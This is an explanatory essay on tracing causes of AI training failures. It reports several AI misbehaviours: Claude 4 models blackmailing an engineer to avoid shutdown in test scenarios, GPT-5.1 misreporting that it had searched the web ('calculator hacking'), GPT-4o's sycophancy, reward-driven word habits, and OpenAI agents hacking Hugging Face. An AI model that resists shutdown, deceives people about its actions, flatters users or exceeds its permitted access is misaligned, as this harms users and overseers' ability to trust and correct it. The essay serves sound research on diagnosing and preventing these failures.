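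OpenAI tested the combination before launch. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are among the metrics OpenAI uses in A/B tests, and they were also one of the new rewards, so a bias in the ratings could have raised both the reward and the test result. Anthropic's check with two reward models had the same weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

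The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the behavior, but it reversed every change at once, so it doesn't isolate the changes responsible. The new system prompt reduced much of the harm without any retraining, so its success doesn't show where in training the behavior arose. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

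OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". It published no ablation, so we don't know how sycophantic a model would have been with only one of the changes, or with all but one. Testing the changes separately presumably meant training a model with each one, and if OpenAI kept those models, it could measure their sycophancy without another training run.

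### Creature words in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a less serious failure in much more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, often in metaphors. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

The investigation found the habit concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asks for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. These figures don't establish the cause. The prompt's request for playfulness could contribute, and people who choose a nerdy personality may well talk more about fantasy games.

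OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favored outputs with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the comparison is within tasks, the result can't be due to some tasks both prompting these words and earning high rewards.

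The reward may not have favored the word itself. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. In that case, "goblin" would be a hitchhiker in Soubki and colleagues' sense. One could test this by replacing the word with a duller noun and scoring the answer again. The distinction matters less for predicting the outcome, because Shapira and colleagues' formula depends only on whether answers with the word tend to score higher. The 76.2% figure also reflects only the direction of the preference in each dataset, not its size.

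OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same factor with and without it. For example, if they rose from 1% to 4% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it, training would have added about the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, as we would expect if changes to shared parameters made the word more likely everywhere. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. This is probably right, but another reward that applied in both conditions could produce the same parallel rise. A training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI did not report one.

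The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse model outputs as SFT examples. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search does not establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from these examples.

### A root cause and an interaction in the same failure

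OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality, yet mentions rose again.

This isn't evidence against the Nerdy reward as the root cause, as another invented example shows. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 100 of every million responses, and training with the Nerdy reward triples the rate to 300. A second model starts at 300 if its SFT data come from the first model's outputs and at 100 if they come from unrelated text. The second model's own reinforcement learning may or may not include the Nerdy reward.

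| Second model's SFT data | Without the Nerdy reward | With the Nerdy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100 | 300 |
| First model's outputs | 300 | 900 |

Reusing the first model's outputs as SFT data adds 200 goblin mentions alone, and so does the reward. Together they add 800, which is 400 more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing the reward from the second model's training lowers the rate from 900 to 300, still three times the original. But if OpenAI had never used the reward on either model, the rate would be 100 whatever the source of the SFT data, because the first model's outputs would have contained no extra goblin mentions.

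The reward is therefore the root cause, in the sense that the habit would not have developed without it. The interaction still matters to a developer who has to repair the second model, because they must deal with the data as well as the reward.

We can't tell which entry in the table GPT-5.5 resembles. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have included the Nerdy reward even though the personality never launched. OpenAI has since removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. If the next model uses fewer of these words, we won't know which of the two measures was responsible. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt.

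### How different are the two cases?

OpenAI traced the goblin references to a source and reported that later training spread them. It attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes rather than any single faulty one. The goblin references would fit easily into a taxonomy organized by training stage, such as Casper and colleagues', but the sycophancy would not.

Some of this contrast may come from differences between the investigations. A program can count mentions of goblins in training outputs, SFT data and live traffic, but someone has to judge whether an answer is sycophantic. OpenAI also published its account of GPT-4o within about a week of the rollout, while the explanation of the creature words was published about five months after the first check on them. A longer investigation of GPT-4o might have found that the ratings reward caused most of the sycophancy.

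The case that the Nerdy reward caused the goblins is fairly strong because the live traffic, the scores and the changes during training all support it. The proposed interaction in GPT-4o is plausible, but OpenAI has not publicly tested it. The company's remedies differ accordingly. To address the goblins, it changed the reward and the data. After the GPT-4o update, it promised mostly better testing, including evaluations for sycophancy and a rule that behavioral problems can block a launch. Such tests could catch another sycophantic model whether one change or several caused the problem.

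### Blackmail by Claude 4

Anthropic's investigation of a more serious failure began with competing explanations. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes:

- Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behavior.
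- The behavior had generalized badly from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues now think the third cause is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, but the blackmail scenarios gave the model tools and a goal to pursue. They suspect that the model treated these scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. In a related test of whether the model would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

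Addressing either part of this explanation helped reduce misbehavior. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the safety chats made reinforcement learning reduce misbehavior faster, even though the chats never required the tools. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting lowered it to about 3%.

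These results are consistent with an interaction between pretraining and safety training, in which bad habits from pretraining cause harm mainly in situations that safety training doesn't cover. However, a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Training on examples of good behavior could suppress blackmail even if the model had learned it from capabilities training.

To rule out the first two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues rely partly on runs in which misbehavior declined during reinforcement learning, even from a baseline without the special documents. Those runs used a smaller, Haiku-class model and only environments that target harmlessness. They are reasonable evidence against the first explanation but much weaker evidence against the second, because they left out reinforcement learning for capabilities, the cause proposed in the second explanation.

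The reward model may also have been faulty. When the team selected examples using the preference model from Claude's RLHF, the results were worse than when it used a language model as judge. The team thinks the preference model was poorly calibrated for these situations.

### Failures that training did not cause

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude's coding answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, none of which involved the models' training. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and the third added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

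The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic attributes the harm to this instruction combined with other prompt changes. This ablation was quick because deleting a line from a prompt requires no retraining. Removing a reward takes much more compute because the model has to be retrained.

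Faults in the surrounding software can also look like limits of the model during training. *CoTrace* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents that work in a computer terminal. The policy never submitted an answer in any run, so every attempt scored zero and training had nothing to reinforce. A prompt missing part of its template and an incorrect working directory caused the failure, which made the model appear incapable of the task. Once the researchers corrected both, the policy began to earn rewards.

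In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) argues that such cases are typical. According to Verma, the reinforcement-learning algorithm is rarely to blame, and developers should check six other causes before adjusting it. The earlier example of malformed search queries comes from the same book.

| Cause | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Data | The starting model solves almost none or almost all of the tasks |
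| Reward | Training reward rises while performance on the task falls |
| Evaluation | The result changes with the test method, or the gain is within random variation |
| Connections between programs | The reward stays flat and no error appears |
| Infrastructure | A healthy run suddenly dies |
| Settings | The run crashes immediately |

This is a sensible order for debugging, but it doesn't show that most failures have a single cause. Tasks that one starting model never solves may suit a stronger one, so the "data" fault is a mismatch between data and policy. Similarly, a setting that crashes one algorithm can be correct for another. A flawed reward leads to failure only when an optimizer exploits it, as in the theorems and gold-model experiments.

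Verma's evidence comes from training with automatically checked rewards on one or a few GPUs, and includes at least one failure of the algorithm. In the first version of a coding agent, the policy lost nearly all its variety within 30 steps and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma attributes this to the way the algorithm capped increases in probability. Changing the algorithm and adding a KL penalty stopped the collapse, though Verma concedes that this combined several fixes and was not a clean ablation.

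Verma made five revisions, and each of the first four exposed another problem. The second version was stable but learned poorly. The third had a bias related to answer length, and the fourth was the first to produce a stable reward signal. The fifth collapsed late because of its learning-rate schedule. The sixth stayed stable but stopped improving, which Verma attributes to tasks that were too hard for a 14-billion-parameter model. A developer who expected one correct repair to fix the whole failure would have discarded the second version's repair, although the later versions depended on the stability it brought.

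Public bug reports give limited support to the emphasis on surrounding software. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) screened 7,075 issues and discussions from seven open-source training frameworks and found 48 reports of training failures. Of these, 23 gave no cause. Another 12 attributed the failure to a mismatch between the program that generates responses and the one that updates the policy. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. But people report a problem to a framework's developers when they suspect the framework, so these reports probably overstate how common such faults are.

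### Replaying failures with one part changed

Meituan routinely looks for the causes of failures when training its customer-service agent for food delivery. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an outside language model inspects the agent's conversations and collects evidence on each confirmed failure. Where feasible, the system then replays the failure while varying the model, the written instructions and the tools independently. Only failures attributed to the model become training data. The others go to whoever maintains the faulty part, so that the model doesn't learn to work around a broken tool.

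If the replays can't isolate a cause, investigators keep the label "multi-cause or unknown" on the case. They need this label because changing one part at a time can lead them to attribute the failure entirely to one of two joint causes, or to wrongly rule out two causes that are each sufficient, as in the earlier examples.

Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with confirmed failures in an offline test fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. This doesn't establish how much the attribution helped, because no ablation compared training with and without it. The ablations compared methods of learning from the repaired failures, and their results are a counterexample to Verma's view of algorithms. With the same kind of small repair dataset, supervised fine-tuning collapsed during training, and preference optimization produced an agent that immediately handed customers over to a human and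 passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. The agent passed 94.1% when it learned from a copy of itself that had also seen the diagnosis and the repair, which is the method Jiang and colleagues chose.

Replays are practical here because the team can swap a model or an instruction without retraining. They can help distinguish errors caused by the model from errors caused by its surroundings, but they can't isolate the effects of each training stage. If SFT and a later reward had jointly caused an error, this system could correctly attribute it to the model without revealing either cause. To investigate further, the team would have to repeat the training with one stage changed.

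### What outsiders cannot check

People outside OpenAI can measure how often GPT-5.5 mentions goblins by asking it thousands of questions, but they cannot confirm that the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of the mentions, because that count comes from private conversations. They would need the reward and the outputs from training to check the 76.2% figure, and checkpoints to test for transfer. They can check even less about the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI has not published the number of changes, the reward weights or the results for the separate candidates.

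Public conversations can partly replace private ones for measuring a model's behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past conversations, had a new model write the next answer, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their estimates for three GPT-5 models differed from the rates after release by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations, and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Outsiders also can't see the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to detect some kinds of misbehavior.

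The method would have caught GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, before the model was released. It was less reliable at predicting rates. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Even an exact forecast would describe only the finished model, so outsiders could use it to show that a failure exists but not which training stage produced it.

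Developers sometimes let outsiders examine their evidence. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded some models based partly on their written reasoning, but concluded that this was unlikely to have made their reasoning substantially harder to monitor. Redwood Research's reviewer judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

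Outsiders had closer access to OpenAI after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Such access could let outsiders verify the goblin counts and read the GPT-4o test results. They could not use it to determine whether the GPT-4o changes interacted unless OpenAI had kept the separate candidate models or was willing to train them again.
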